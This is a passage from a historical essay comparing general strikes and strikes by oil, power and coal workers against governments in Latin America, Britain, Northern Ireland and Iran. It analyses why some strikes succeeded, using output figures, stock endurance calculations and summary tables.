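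Parkman cites a detailed study by Joseph Doyle, completed in 1967, which established that civilians and officers had planned the strike and the military revolt in advance to reinforce each other, so the revolt was not simply a response to the strike. The strike showed wavering officers that the capital was against Pérez Jiménez, and it tied down the police while the navy moved. The navy gave the strikers armed support, without which a crowd with stones could not have held Caracas against tanks for long.

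Venezuela depended on oil exports, but oil workers can have had little to do with the result. The main fields lay around Lake Maracaibo, hundreds of miles from the fighting in Caracas. Even if every well had shut at noon on the 21st, the treasury would have lost very little from two days without exports before the president flew out. Venezuelans did not try a long oil stoppage against a government until the strike of 2002–03.

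### Cuba, April 1958

Fidel Castro's movement also tried to use a general strike against Batista that spring. Its guerrillas were still a small force in the eastern mountains, and its leaders in the cities hoped that the strike, backed by armed groups and sabotage, would bring down the government.

The organisers kept the date secret to surprise the police, so workers had no warning either. They broadcast the strike call over seized radio stations at about 11 in the morning on 9 April, when most people were at work and few were listening. The official union confederation, whose leader Eusebio Mujal backed Batista, told members that strikers would lose their jobs. The movement had its own workers' front, but it had little support in the workplaces, and its organisers had largely kept out the Communists, who had more. Saboteurs blacked out part of Havana, but the power workers did not shut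 the system down, and the buses kept running. The strike was stronger in Santiago and a few provincial towns. In Havana it was over by the end of the day, and police killed scores of people there and elsewhere.

Sabotage was a poor substitute for a strike by the power workers, because repair crews can mend a blown cable overnight if they are at work. The army had no reason to reconsider its loyalty to Batista, because the strike had shown that his opponents were weaker than many people had thought.

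Batista stayed in power for almost nine more months, until his army had begun to collapse. When he fled on 1 January 1959, Castro called another general strike to stop the generals in Havana from forming a government. The strike held. Many of the workers who had ignored the call in April now faced no police willing to punish them, so the strike's success was more a result of Batista's defeat than a cause of it.

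### Uruguay, June and July 1973

Uruguay's unions had planned since the mid-1960s to answer a military coup with a general strike and occupy their workplaces. On 27 June 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry, backed by the army, dissolved parliament. The national union federation, the CNT, stopped work the same day. Workers occupied hundreds of factories, as well as hospitals, banks and the state oil refinery at La Teja in Montevideo. Students occupied the university.

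The CNT had far more organisational power than any Salvadoran strike committee, and the refinery workers added positional power. When the refinery's flare went out, much of the city could see that production had stopped.

The government banned the CNT on 30 June and sent soldiers to clear the plants, but workers often reoccupied them after the troops left. The army put the refinery's staff under military orders, and some returned to the controls but worked slowly. A decree of 4 July then let employers dismiss strikers without compensation. Unlike the Salvadoran strikers, whose employers had paid them to stay away, the Uruguayans now risked losing both their wages and their jobs. Buses returned to the streets, and other workplaces began to reopen. On 9 July thousands of people marched through central Montevideo until soldiers and police dispersed them and arrested opposition leaders. The CNT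 called off the strike on 11 July, after 15 days.

Some union leaders had hoped that part of the army would defect. In February the officers had issued communiqués promising land reform and an attack on corruption, and the Communists, who were strong in the CNT, thought a progressive wing of the army might refuse to repress workers. No such wing emerged. Two weeks was also too short for the loss of the refinery to stop the army, and the strikers' money was running out faster than the army's diesel.

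Parkman's explanation of Cuba in 1935 fits Uruguay well, although her study ends in the early 1960s. The officers were taking power for themselves, not protecting an unpopular president whom they could replace, and a victory for the CNT would have ended their rule. They removed Bordaberry in 1976 and governed until 1985.

### Peru, July 1977

The military had ruled Peru since 1968, and many unions supported its early land reform and nationalisations. General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, who took over in 1975, turned to austerity as foreign debts grew, and in June 1977 his government raised fuel and food prices. The main union federations, though rivals, agreed to hold a joint one-day general strike on 19 July.

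The strike was Peru's largest in decades. Factories and most public transport in Lima stopped, and people in the poor districts on the city's edge blocked the roads. The government had already declared a state of emergency, and its troops and police killed at least six people. It then let employers dismiss the strike's organisers. By the usual estimate, about 5,000 union leaders and activists lost their jobs, and the factories lost much of the organisation that had made the strike possible.

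On 28 July, nine days after the strike, Morales Bermúdez announced elections for a constituent assembly in 1978 and a return to civilian government in 1980. He kept to both dates. The strike probably led the government to set those dates and made delay harder, rather than persuading the army to leave. The government had already anticipated a handover to civilians in a draft plan published in February, and the generals were short of money, at odds with their creditors and tired of being blamed for prices.

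On 19 July the generals saw how many people would act together against them, even under a state of emergency. This mattered more than the lost work, because one day's stoppage in the mines or on the railways could not have cost the state enough to make it give in. The generals could also leave power at little risk, since they had three years to arrange the handover and nobody was in a position to put them on trial. The Uruguayan officers of 1973 had only just taken power and had no such reason to give it up.

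In the table below, the time to the ruler's exit runs from the start of the general strike, not from earlier walkouts by single groups.

| Case | Rail, oil and power workers | Others who stopped | Army and police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, August 1933 | Trains stopped in the east; power staff locked in | Bus and lorry drivers, dockers, shops, garages, civil servants | Main Havana units demanded that Machado go | Machado left after about a week |
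| Cuba, March 1935 | Trains stopped in the east; power workers walked out | Students, teachers, civil servants, dockers, bus crews | United; ran services and forced people to work | Strike crushed within days |
| El Salvador, May 1944 | One railway early, the other on the last day; power company's office staff only | Students, professionals, banks, shops; employers paid staff | Rebels purged in April; Martínez refused to order troops to fire | Martínez resigned after three days |
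| Guatemala, June 1944 | Railwaymen struck | Students, teachers, lawyers, shops, factories | Fired on a march; put transport under military discipline | Ubico resigned after five days |
| Venezuela, January 1958 | Little part in the outcome | Newspapers, shops, factories and buses in Caracas | Navy and Caracas garrison changed sides, partly by prior plan | Pérez Jiménez fled in under two days |
| Cuba, April 1958 | Power system stayed up apart from sabotage | Scattered workplaces, mostly outside Havana | Loyal to Batista | Strike failed in Havana within a day |
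| Uruguay, June–July 1973 | Occupied the state refinery | Factory, bank and hospital workers, students | United behind the coup | Strike called off after 15 days |
| Peru, July 1977 | One-day stoppage, too short to cut revenue much | Factory and transport workers, residents of poor districts | United; killed protesters | About 5,000 dismissals, then a timetable for civilian rule |

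## Coal and power workers against British governments, 1972 to 1985

Coal and power workers in the United Kingdom confronted elected governments, which voters could remove without a strike. Their disputes are useful here because officials recorded, often in megawatts or tonnes, whether others could do the strikers' work and how long the country could manage without it. Few rulers in the earlier cases left such figures.

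### The miners' strikes of 1972 and 1974

On 9 January 1972 the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) began its first official national strike since 1926, over pay. The strike closed all 289 pits at a time when coal produced three-quarters of the country's electricity, according to the Macau Daily Times. Power stations had coal stocks, and many commentators thought the miners would give in first. The miners therefore sent "flying pickets" to power stations, ports and depots, where they persuaded drivers to turn back.

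The best-known picket was at Saltley, a Birmingham depot that held tens of thousands of tons of coke. On 10 February thousands of local engineering workers joined the miners outside, and the police closed the gates. Nobody could deliver the coke, so it no longer helped the government to hold out. Ministers had declared a state of emergency the day before, and homes and factories were losing power by rota. The miners accepted a much improved offer and returned to work on 28 February.

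The miners had even more leverage in the winter of 1973–74, because Arab oil producers had cut their exports and the price of oil had soared. The NUM banned overtime in November. From 1 January 1974 Edward Heath's Conservative government let most businesses use electricity on only three consecutive days a week. Hospitals, supermarkets and newspaper presses were exempt, and television had to stop at 10.30 pm. The three-day week began more than a month before the full strike, when the miners were only refusing overtime, but *The Official History of Privatisation, Vol. II* attributes it to the strike and to pickets who targeted power station stocks.

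Heath called an election for 28 February rather than pay the miners, and asked voters to back him. The Conservatives won more votes than Labour but only 297 seats to Labour's 301, and Heath resigned on 4 March. Labour settled with the miners within days. Heath is unlikely to have called an election that winter without the strike, but the result was too close to attribute to the miners alone. Prices were rising fast, and Heath had lost the support of the Ulster Unionist Party, which had traditionally sat with the Conservatives but now opposed an agreement he had negotiated. The party won seven seats in Northern Ireland, and with those Heath would have led the largest group in Parliament.

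### The Ulster Workers' Council strike, May 1974

Heath's ministers made the Sunningdale Agreement in England in December 1973. Under it, Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists would share power in a Northern Ireland Executive, and a Council of Ireland would link the province with the Irish Republic. The Executive took office on 1 January 1974 under Brian Faulkner, a unionist. The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), a small committee of militant Protestant unionists known as loyalists, set out to bring down the Executive.

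According to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994), the miners' success encouraged the UWC to use electricity as a political weapon. Billy Kelly, who organised the power workers, considered relying on electricity alone, but Harry Murray, a shipyard shop steward, thought oil mattered more. One day in March, Murray walked some four miles through Belfast's harbour estate looking for oil workers who would help, and met two men who agreed to come to a meeting. In early May, Kelly warned Murray that if they did not strike soon they would have to wait until October or November, because a power cut would do less harm in the long summer evenings.

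The UWC had very little organisational power, so it depended on loyalist paramilitaries. The largest group, the Ulster Defence Association (UDA), had an estimated 6,000 members. Its commander, Andy Tyrie, told the UWC that the strike would not take place until he said it could.

On 14 May the Northern Ireland Assembly rejected a motion against Sunningdale by 44 votes to 28, and Murray announced a general strike. Ernest Baird, a loyalist politician, had already told the Assembly that the power workers would cut output to about 400 megawatts. The province was using about 725 megawatts, of which industry took a third at most. Baird said that John Hume, the minister of commerce, would have to decide who went without power and would be responsible for any hardship in homes or hospitals.

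Most people went to work the next morning. By lunchtime power workers had cut output to 60% of normal, and districts were losing power in turn for four hours at a time. *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a press report of 19 May in Papers Past, put the supply at about half the province's needs. Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, puts it at about a third by the 20th.

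Cutting electricity in stages gave the strikers something to bargain with. They published a list of essential services, issued permits for petrol, and offered to keep homes and hospitals supplied if the government cut off industry. Ministers could not easily accept, because they would have been closing factories on the strikers' behalf.

The biggest power station, Ballylumford, stood near the port of Larne. Paramilitaries sealed off Larne on the first day. Because they controlled the approach to the station, they could reduce the electricity supply without consulting Kelly.

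The effect of the power cuts is hard to separate from that of the threats. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* lists the Sirocco engineering works among the factories that closed on the first day for lack of power. But Anderson describes Sirocco as still running when Bob Pagels of the UWC arrived. Pagels walked between the machines shaking his fist, and many workers left soon afterwards. At the Harland and Wolff shipyard, organisers asked workers at a lunchtime meeting whether they opposed Sunningdale and treated the answer as a vote to strike. Rumours spread that cars left in the yard would be burnt. On the first Friday, loyalists wrecked pubs that had stayed open in Ballymena, and gunmen murdered a Catholic publican and his brother near the town.

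### Could the army have run the power stations?

On 18 May the Executive learned that the army could not run the power stations alone. Merlyn Rees, the Northern Ireland secretary, later explained to Parliament that servicemen could maintain only limited services, and in some areas only with the managers' co-operation, which "was not forthcoming" (Hansard, 1974).

Officials explained the difficulty more fully when loyalists threatened another strike in 1977. Their planning paper, PRONI (1977), held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland, estimated that servicemen with technical experience could produce 450 to 550 megawatts if the electricity service's managers directed them. Peak demand in May was 750 to 850 megawatts, so they could have met about half to three-quarters of it. That was roughly enough for households, with little left for industry.

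Getting servicemen in to replace the strikers was the harder part, because the government would first have had to cause the total blackout it feared. Power workers had made it clear that they would not work beside servicemen, and one or two people who knew the plant could black out the system in moments. Managers would therefore have had to shut down the whole system and wait for the unwilling workers to leave before any servicemen entered. The servicemen would have needed up to 12 hours to deploy and about 24 more to learn the plant before they could begin to raise output.

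The same officials thought the system might collapse if output fell below 350 to 450 megawatts. By 20 May 1974 the strikers had probably cut output well below that, to about 240 megawatts, a third of the 725 that Baird quoted.

Historians still argue about whether ministers gave up too easily. Aveyard (2015), in *'We couldn't do a Prague'*, cites one historian's charge that the defence secretary refused to keep service technicians at less than seven days' notice. He finds no evidence of a refusal and attributes the delay to the difficulty of assembling the right people. Soldiers could also have cleared roads, and people complained from the second day that they were not doing so. The police often removed barricades only after workers had reached them and gone home. Paddy Devlin, a minister in the Executive, believed that it had lost thousands of supporters because the organisers were not arrested.

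### The fall of the Executive

On 22 May the Executive offered to postpone parts of the Sunningdale Agreement until 1977, and the strikers refused. Three days later the prime minister, Harold Wilson, spoke on television about people "sponging" on Britain, and some Protestants began wearing small sponges in their lapels. Ministers from the SDLP, the main nationalist party, threatened to resign unless the army acted.

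At 5 a.m. on 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations and two oil depots. According to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), less oil moved in the first few hours than had moved under the strikers' permits. The UWC answered that the army would now have to supply everything, including bread and milk, and that the Ballylumford power station would close at midnight. The station's manual workers walked out and left technical staff to keep it going.

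Faulkner wanted a mediator to talk to the UWC. Rees refused to negotiate, and on 28 May Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned. The Executive ceased to exist, London resumed direct rule, and the UWC called off the strike the next day.

In *The Road to Sunningdale & the Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, Edwards quotes Devlin calling the strike a coup by armed men. That describes the first three days well. After the first week, though, factories would have had too little electricity to reopen even if the barricades had been removed. Melaugh gives most weight to a third cause, the alienation of Protestants who came to support the strike or at least put up with it. Rees took much the same view, and later said that Britain "couldn't do a Prague", meaning it could not send troops against a popular movement as the Soviet Union had in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

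The second loyalist strike, in May 1977, helps separate these causes. The army was no better able to run Ballylumford than in 1974, but this time the station's workers said they would carry on if they had safe passage. The police concentrated on protecting people who wanted to work, the shipyard stayed open, and the strike failed. The power workers' position gave them the same leverage in both years, but in 1977 they were unwilling to use it and could not be frightened into doing so. The strikers' aim was also harder to achieve in 1977. They wanted London to restore majority rule in the province and crack down harder on the IRA, whereas in 1974 they had only needed to bring down a five-month-old coalition.

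That coalition was unusually easy to topple because the Executive did not command the soldiers and could only ask for help. The soldiers obeyed their orders throughout, but the orders came from Wilson's government in London, which was never in danger itself.

### How the Conservatives prepared

In 1977, while the Conservatives were in opposition, a policy group under the MP Nicholas Ridley considered how to run the nationalised industries and eventually sell them. The group's *Ridley Report* had a confidential annex on strikes, which reached *The Economist* in May 1978.

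The annex sorted industries by the government's chance of winning. Ridley's group thought a Conservative government could beat railwaymen, steelworkers or civil servants, and suggested that it might provoke such a fight to discourage others. Against a strike in electricity or gas it saw "really very few defences" and advised ministers to take special care not to provoke the workers. It thought coal the likeliest battleground, and there a government could prepare:

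- keep as much coal as possible, above all at the power stations, and plan for imports;
- fit coal-fired power stations to burn oil as well;
- get haulage firms to recruit non-union drivers who would cross picket lines;
- form a large mobile police squad, to prevent another Saltley;
- cut the state benefits that helped strikers to hold out.

Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, was not ready when miners threatened to strike over pit closures in February 1981, and it backed down. In the summers of 1981 to 1983, the Central Electricity Generating Board moved surplus coal from the pits to the power stations, where pickets at the pits could not cut it off. The government bore the extra cost. Power station stocks reached a record 34 million tonnes in October 1983. An overtime ban by the National Union of Mineworkers and the winter then reduced them to 23 million by March 1984, according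 to *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, a History Today article by David Metz, who was a civil servant in the Department of Energy at the time of these events.

The government also cut benefits for strikers' families in 1980. Chief constables could already send officers from one force to another through a national centre created after Saltley.

### The miners' strike of 1984–85

In March 1984 the National Coal Board announced plans to close about 20 pits. Miners in Yorkshire and Scotland walked out, and the NUM, now led by Arthur Scargill, spread the strike without holding a national ballot. About 142,000 miners eventually joined. But in Nottinghamshire, one of the largest coalfields, 73% had voted against striking, and most of the men there kept working. At the end of March about 60 of the country's 170 pits were producing at least some coal.

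Police stopped cars carrying pickets towards Nottinghamshire and escorted miners to work. On 18 June about 5,000 pickets tried to close the Orgreave coking plant in Yorkshire, much as pickets had closed Saltley. Thousands of police, some on horseback, drove them back, and the lorries got through. By the end of the strike the police had made more than 11,000 arrests.

In the endurance formula, S / (D − R), R is the replacement output, which here is coal from the working pits. Metz writes that the March stocks would have lasted about six months in a solid strike, with oil and nuclear stations generating as much as they could. Dividing those stocks of 23 million tonnes by 26 weeks gives a coal burn of roughly 885,000 tonnes a week. The table combines that figure with the deliveries he reports from the working pits.

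| Deliveries (tonnes a week) | When the pits reached this level | Endurance from March 1984 | Stocks run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A solid strike | 26 weeks | September 1984 |
| 300,000 | Early April | 39 weeks | December 1984 |
| 450,000 | End of May | 53 weeks | March 1985 |
| 650,000 | September | 98 weeks | January 1986 |

The strike lasted 51 weeks. Estimates of how long coal stocks would have lasted are rough, since power stations burn more in winter and the government would have had to start rationing well before the yards were empty. Metz thinks the government would have been in a strong position for only about three months of a solid strike.

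Ministers also calculated how long coal supplies would last, and they disagreed. In July 1984 Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, privately warned Thatcher that supplies would run out in mid-January 1985, even with coal from the pits still working. Sir Walter Marshall, who ran the Central Electricity Generating Board, then told her that supplies were safe until June 1985 and that he was aiming to make them last until November, according to Jones, in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners' strike*. Marshall's forecast depended almost entirely on coal from Nottinghamshire and the other working pits.

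Power stations still had 15.5 million tonnes of coal at the end of August, according to ministers in Hansard (1984). At September's rate of deliveries, this would last 66 weeks, until early December 1985, which was close to Marshall's target. Without coal from the working pits, the stock would have run out by about New Year.

Marshall had also reduced the need for coal by running oil-fired stations beyond their rated capacity and keeping some nuclear stations going past their overhaul dates. In the early 1980s coal had generated over 80% of Britain's electricity. Between April and December 1984 oil supplied 44%, measured by fuel used, as a minister reported in Hansard (1985). Stan Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, put the extra cost at £20 million a week, which would come to about £1 billion over the whole strike. Few governments could have afforded that, and Heath's could not have done it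 in 1974, when oil was scarce and expensive.

The government tried to keep other workers out of the dispute. Jones writes in *Thatcher's promise to fight the enemy within* that it bought off sympathy strikes in the docks and on the railways. The most dangerous moment for the government came in October, when the pit deputies, the safety officials without whom no mine could legally operate, voted to strike. Their strike could have closed the Nottinghamshire pits. The Coal Board made concessions on how it would review closures, and the deputies called off their strike the day before it was due to start.

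### Stocks or division?

Metz believes the miners lost because they were divided, and that the government was lucky. He finds it hard to see what could have stopped them from winning if all of them had gone on strike, and in the autumn instead of the spring. NUM leaders probably avoided a national ballot because they expected to lose it, but without one the Nottinghamshire miners could say nobody had asked them whether to strike.

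The arithmetic mostly supports Metz. Stocks alone would have lasted until September at best, and the most determined strikers were still out the following March. But the stocks kept the power stations running long enough for the divisions among the miners to matter. With a third as much coal in the yards and the same pits working, the stations would have run out in about three months, long before deliveries reached their September level. Metz may also be too sure that a solid strike would have won. In late September Robin Butler, Thatcher's principal private secretary, suggested using the coal lying at strikebound pits. Ministers could have tried that much earlier, along with more imports and rationing for industry, though pickets would have resisted every load.

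Miners began returning to work faster in November, and by February more than half of the NUM's members were working. A delegate conference ordered the rest back on 3 March 1985, with no agreement on closures. The power station workers had kept working throughout the year and burned the oil. Their union leaders had told Marshall privately that a victory for Scargill would undermine their own moderate leadership. If the power station workers had walked out, the coal in the yards would have been of little use, because the government had no one else who could run the stations on that scale.

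## Iran's oil strikes and the fall of the Shah, 1978 to 1979

Oil exports paid for most of what Iran's government spent in the 1970s, but the industry employed only about 2.3% of the country's workers, or 4.5% with its subcontractors. In the summer of 1978 Iran produced about six million barrels a day. By early January 1979 output had fallen to roughly 240,000 barrels a day and exports had stopped. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had reigned since 1941, left the country on 16 January.

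Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, reconstructs the strikes from reports by SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, strikers' leaflets, and interviews with 20 oil workers. In Jafari's account, a handful of militants started almost every strike. That may partly reflect these sources, since most of the workers quoted were active strikers, and SAVAK's officers looked for agitators everywhere.

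### A housing protest at the Tehran refinery

Protests against the Shah began without the oil workers. In January 1978 a newspaper defamed Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric, and five people died when seminary students clashed with police in the city of Qom. Mourners gathered 40 days later, more people died, and the cycle repeated until it faded in June. On 19 August arsonists burned a cinema in Abadan, the southern city with Iran's largest refinery, and killed more than 400 people. Much of the evidence points to Islamist activists, but the public blamed SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. Militant oil workers could now tell their colleagues that the state behind even their small grievances was willing to kill its own citizens.

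Many of those grievances concerned housing. Urban households of production and transport workers spent 19% of their budgets on it in 1971 and nearly 30% in 1976. In July 1978 a secret strike committee at the Tehran refinery gave the oil company two months to help with rents. On 8 September about 200 workers and their families put up tents in the refinery's car park. The same morning the government declared martial law in 12 cities, and soldiers killed 79 demonstrators in Tehran's Zhaleh Square. Iranians came to call the day Black Friday. Late on 9 September two tanks and dozens of soldiers came to clear the tents. The next morning, 500 of the refinery's 1,500 employees went on strike.

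The refinery kept running because its white-collar staff stayed in the control rooms. Blue-collar and white-collar workers had different pay, housing and canteens throughout the industry, and each group often struck without the other.

By the third week of September strikes had reached Khuzestan, the south-western province with most of the oil. SAVAK counted 21 strikes and about 11,000 strikers there between 17 and 26 September. Another estimate put the number of oil workers on strike across the country at 30,000 by the 24th. The strikers wanted higher wages, company housing and allowances for shift work and bad weather. In the oil fields, blue-collar workers presented 48 demands, headed by a 50% pay rise.

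The National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) granted many of these demands in early October, and most of its strikers went back to work. The government also gave 900,000 civil servants a 25% raise, at a cost of $1.5 billion a year. But on 5 October more than 50,000 government employees walked out for better pay after seeing strikers win it.

### Soldiers in the Abadan refinery

Abadan's refinery workers were slow to join. Many of the older ones sympathised with Tudeh, the communist party, and believed in patient bargaining. The company and SAVAK also watched Abadan more closely than other places. A Tehran striker sent an Abadan worker a headscarf, to suggest that the men there were behaving like women.

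On 7 October young white-collar workers from the refinery's stores held a two-hour sit-in over pay, housing and job grades, and gave management a week to respond. About 80 of them gathered again on 14 October. Within an hour troops and SAVAK officers arrived, arrested eight of them, and drove the rest out to different parts of the city.

Many refinery workers with no interest in the stores' grading system were outraged that managers had let the army in. One speaker complained that after 30 years' service an employee still could not bring a match into the refinery, while soldiers walked in with rifles. On 16 October the Central Workshop struck, and within two days more than 5,000 oil workers in Abadan had stopped work. The head of the refinery announced he had accepted 18 of their 74 demands. The strikers replied that they would stay out until the company made amends for the humiliation. They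 wanted an apology, the dismissal of the general who ran refinery security, and punishment for the soldiers.

NIOC soon agreed to a 12.5% pay rise, but it would not sack the general or have the soldiers punished. The authorities had sent troops to disperse 80 people, which turned a dispute the company could settle into one about how the country was governed. Most strikers did not yet see it that way. A white-collar striker told the newspaper *Ettela'at* around 20 October that their action was not political.

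A stoppage of a few hours on 21 October helped to change their minds. Workers at the oil depot in Rey, outside Tehran, stopped deliveries, and drivers crowded the capital's petrol stations until midnight, even after the radio announced a settlement. Oil workers saw from the next day's front pages how much disruption a few of them could cause.

By then the strike had spread to the main oil fields and to Kharg Island, where tankers loaded Iran's exports. The head of NIOC, Houshang Ansari, came to Abadan on 22 October to negotiate with nine elected representatives. He offered money, and at times lost his temper and threatened to call the army. One of the strike's leaders later told Jafari that they took the results of the talks back to the workers but "hoped they would refuse". The Central Workshop resumed its strike on 28 October. The process workers, who ran the production units, joined the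 next day and nearly halted the refinery.

In Ahwaz, the centre of the oil fields, office staff elected one representative for every 50 employees by signing their names next to a candidate's name on a wall. Their 60-member committee demanded an end to martial law, the release of all political prisoners, the departure of foreign staff and the abolition of SAVAK. Ansari would discuss only the economic demands.

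Office and field workers were still divided. When one white-collar supervisor asked blue-collar workers at a remote production unit to join the strike, they reminded him that his colleagues had kept working while they were on strike. He and a few others then closed a valve on the pipeline that three such units shared, which allowed them to stop all three without persuading the workers there.

By early November about 37,000 oil workers were on strike in the south. Output had fallen from more than six million barrels a day to little more than one million. In late October only four of the 14 loading berths at Kharg were open, and about 30 tankers were waiting. On 30 October the strikers' representatives decided to keep producing 350,000 barrels a day for Iranian consumers, so that the public would not turn against them.

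### How the army broke the first strike

On 31 October the governor of Khuzestan, a general, sent troops to occupy all the major oil fields and refineries. NIOC posted about 100 managers and senior staff to the Abadan refinery, and in Ahwaz the authorities evicted some strikers from their company houses. On the night of 4 November soldiers cleared a sit-in from the refinery's offices. They arrested about 160 workers that night and the next morning, along with some 60 students, teachers and others. *Le Monde* reported two deaths, which other accounts do not mention. The raid turned opinion in Abadan towards the radicals, and a blue-collar committee that had played down politics made ending martial law and freeing the prisoners its main demands.

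The Shah appointed a military government under General Gholam Reza Azhari on 6 November. It threatened to sack or arrest anyone who refused to work, and in the following weeks it arrested about 200 leaders of the oil strikes. On 12 November troops with batons and bayonets entered the Abadan refinery, and over the next few days they took workers from their homes and marched some of them to their jobs. The governor also granted a 22% pay rise and most of the strikers' other economic demands.

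Some of the strikers who returned to work did very little. Iranian law let an employer dismiss a worker after six days' absence, so strikers came in on the fifth day, then left again. They also kept their wages and company houses for much of the autumn, so striking cost them far less than it cost Britain's miners six years later.

The government brought in retired oil workers and navy technicians to replace the strikers. According to Jafari, some of the navy men did not know which way oil was supposed to flow through the pipelines, and at the Aghajari field they did an estimated $3 million of damage. By 19 November about 80% of the southern oil workers were back, and by the 24th output was close to normal. The replacements had been of limited use, and the army had restored production mainly by forcing the strikers to work.

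Only the Tehran refinery held out. White-collar staff were still running the plant, so the blue-collar strikers had considered blowing up pipelines and pumping stations with the help of the Fada'iyan, a Marxist guerrilla group. Instead, on 6 November, the strikers marched into the canteen, where white-collar sympathisers, by arrangement, stood up and greeted them with flowers. The rest of the staff joined the strike. But the southern fields were producing again, so a shutdown at one refinery did not cut exports.

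### The political strike of December

The strikers had no national organisation in November, when the Tehran workers set up a Common Syndicate. By January it linked the strike committees of several refineries with those of the pipeline, gas and petrochemical workers. One of its subcommittees raised money for strikers, and another dealt with the railways, the electricity company and the universities.

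Khomeini called for an indefinite general strike from 2 December, the start of the holy month of Moharram, and oil workers called one in their own industry. They promised to keep the valves closed until the Shah was dead. Output fell from just under six million barrels a day on 2 December to 3.8 million on 4 December.

The process workers at Abadan again stayed at work. Their colleagues set fire to the bus that collected them, threatened them by telephone and beat several of them, one so badly that he went to hospital. The process workers joined the strike on 10 December. At Gachsaran, an Islamist oil worker named Mohammad Zeyd Behbahani recalled that organisers agreed to warn strike-breakers twice and then bomb their houses. He said they also agreed to kill any man who still went to work if the wells could not run without him. Behbahani justified this by pointing to the government's own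 threats. As in Northern Ireland in 1974, we therefore can't assume that everyone who stayed away supported the strike.

On 14 December Abadan's military commander gathered some of the process workers and persuaded them to return. But their unit needed repairs and the maintenance workers were still on strike, so production stopped again on the 16th. That day colonels arrived with eight lorries of soldiers to force the workshop staff to return. The government threatened strikers with dismissal, and output rose briefly to 2.2 million barrels a day on the 17th, but more than 6,000 oil workers responded to such threats by resigning.

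The government was also losing its foreign experts. About 1,200 westerners worked in the southern fields, half of them for the company that ran the fields for a foreign consortium. In November a bomb damaged the car of the company's American head. On 23 December gunmen in Ahwaz killed his deputy, Paul Grimm, and an Iranian oil manager, and most of the foreigners left over the following weeks. Iran's oil exports stopped within days of the killings.

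| Date | Output (barrels a day) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | About 6 million | Normal production |
| Early November 1978 | Little more than 1 million | Fields, refineries and Kharg Island on strike |
| 19 November | Over 3 million | Army and pay rises had brought about 80% back |
| 2 December | Just under 6 million | Second strike begins |
| 4 December | 3.8 million | Offshore platforms, Ahwaz and Marun fields join |
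| Mid-December | Well under 1 million | Gachsaran and Abadan's process workers join |
| 17 December | 2.2 million | Government threatens dismissals |
| Early January 1979 | About 240,000 | Exports have stopped |

The figures up to 17 December come from Jafari, who also reports that every million barrels Iran failed to sell cost it about $12.5 million. With output five million barrels a day below normal, Iran was losing more than $60 million a day. But the state held over $10 billion in foreign reserves, enough to replace the missing income for about five months. Lost revenue frightened ministers and would eventually have ruined them, but it cannot have forced the Shah out by mid-January.

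### Fuel in January 1979

The shortage of fuel inside Iran was more urgent. Winter demand was about 960,000 barrels a day, and the fields were producing about a quarter of that. The gap, D − R in the endurance formula, was therefore about 720,000 barrels a day. Each 10 million barrels in storage would have covered it for 14 days, or a little over 10 if the strikers had produced nothing. Iranians queued for hours for kerosene, which they used for cooking and heating their homes.

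The army and police probably needed less than 240,000 barrels a day. If the generals could have taken everything the fields still produced, had it refined and moved it to their bases, they could have kept their vehicles running for months. In December some strikers wanted to stop even the output for home use, because they believed it was going to the army or to Israel, which got 60% of its oil from Iran. In a letter to a moderate ayatollah, strikers in the south claimed that 60% of the fuel meant for Iranians was going to Israel and the army. Jafari treats the claim as propaganda, though the army certainly depended on the refineries.

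Azhari's government also sought fuel from abroad. On 16 December an Iranian oil executive reported that the American company Mobil had agreed to send Iran some of its own kerosene from a refinery in Italy and buy Soviet kerosene for its regular customers. Imports could have kept some stoves alight, but customs staff and dockers were also on strike, so getting the fuel ashore and into the towns would have been difficult.

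### Khomeini's committee

Khomeini was slow to take an interest in the oil strikes. He first mentioned strikes, in passing, on 13 October 1978, and focused on the oil workers only after the Shah complained about them on television in early November. His followers were a minority on the strike committees, where leftists were better organised. An Islamist worker hired in 1977 recalled that only a few of 150 recruits fasted during Ramadan.

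Khomeini's allies had money, and by December 1978 the strikers depended increasingly on the bazaar and the clergy. In September the government had closed the bank account of the Tehran refinery's union. Students collected 2.5 million toman for the strikers, but this was not enough, so the strike committee went to Ayatollah Mahmoud Taleqani, a left-leaning cleric whom some of its members had met in prison. He put them in touch with bazaar merchants, who gave generously. Mehdi Araqi, an experienced Islamist activist, also joined the committee. In Ahwaz, Khomeini's representative handed out the strike money.

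In late November, SAVAK also asked two clerics in the Abadan area to counter communist influence among the workers. One of them, Gholamhossein Jami, was already distributing Khomeini's messages to the refinery.

On 16 December Khomeini said that the government had tricked oil workers into producing 600,000 barrels a day for export by pretending it was for home use. He said it was their religious duty to widen the strike and stop the exports. On 29 December, with exports at a standstill, he appointed a committee to get oil flowing again for Iranians. Its leader was Mehdi Bazargan, an engineer and liberal Islamic politician who had helped to run the oil industry after its nationalisation in 1951, and its members included the cleric Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. Jafari calls it the Oil Strikes Coordinating Committee.

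Bazargan and Rafsanjani flew to Abadan and toured the oil fields and refineries, asking strikers to produce enough oil for domestic use but none for export. Some objected that they had not been consulted, or that the army would take the oil. But the strikers had kept 350,000 barrels a day flowing in October to keep public support, so it was hard for them to refuse, and anyone who did could now be blamed for cold houses. Enough agreed that output began rising during January, and young volunteers distributed the fuel in some neighbourhoods.

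Khomeini's committee asked the strikers for oil and got a good part of what the government had failed to obtain by force. Many Iranians could see that the Shah's ministers no longer decided whether people had heating. The committee also gave Khomeini authority over the strikers that he had lacked in October. Before it arrived, the strikers' elected committees had decided how much to pump and for whom. Afterwards they negotiated those questions with his envoys, who controlled much of their money and could appeal directly to the public. Javad Khatami, the leftist engineer who had proposed the Ahwaz staff association, resigned from the strike leadership early in 1979 in protest at clerical interference.

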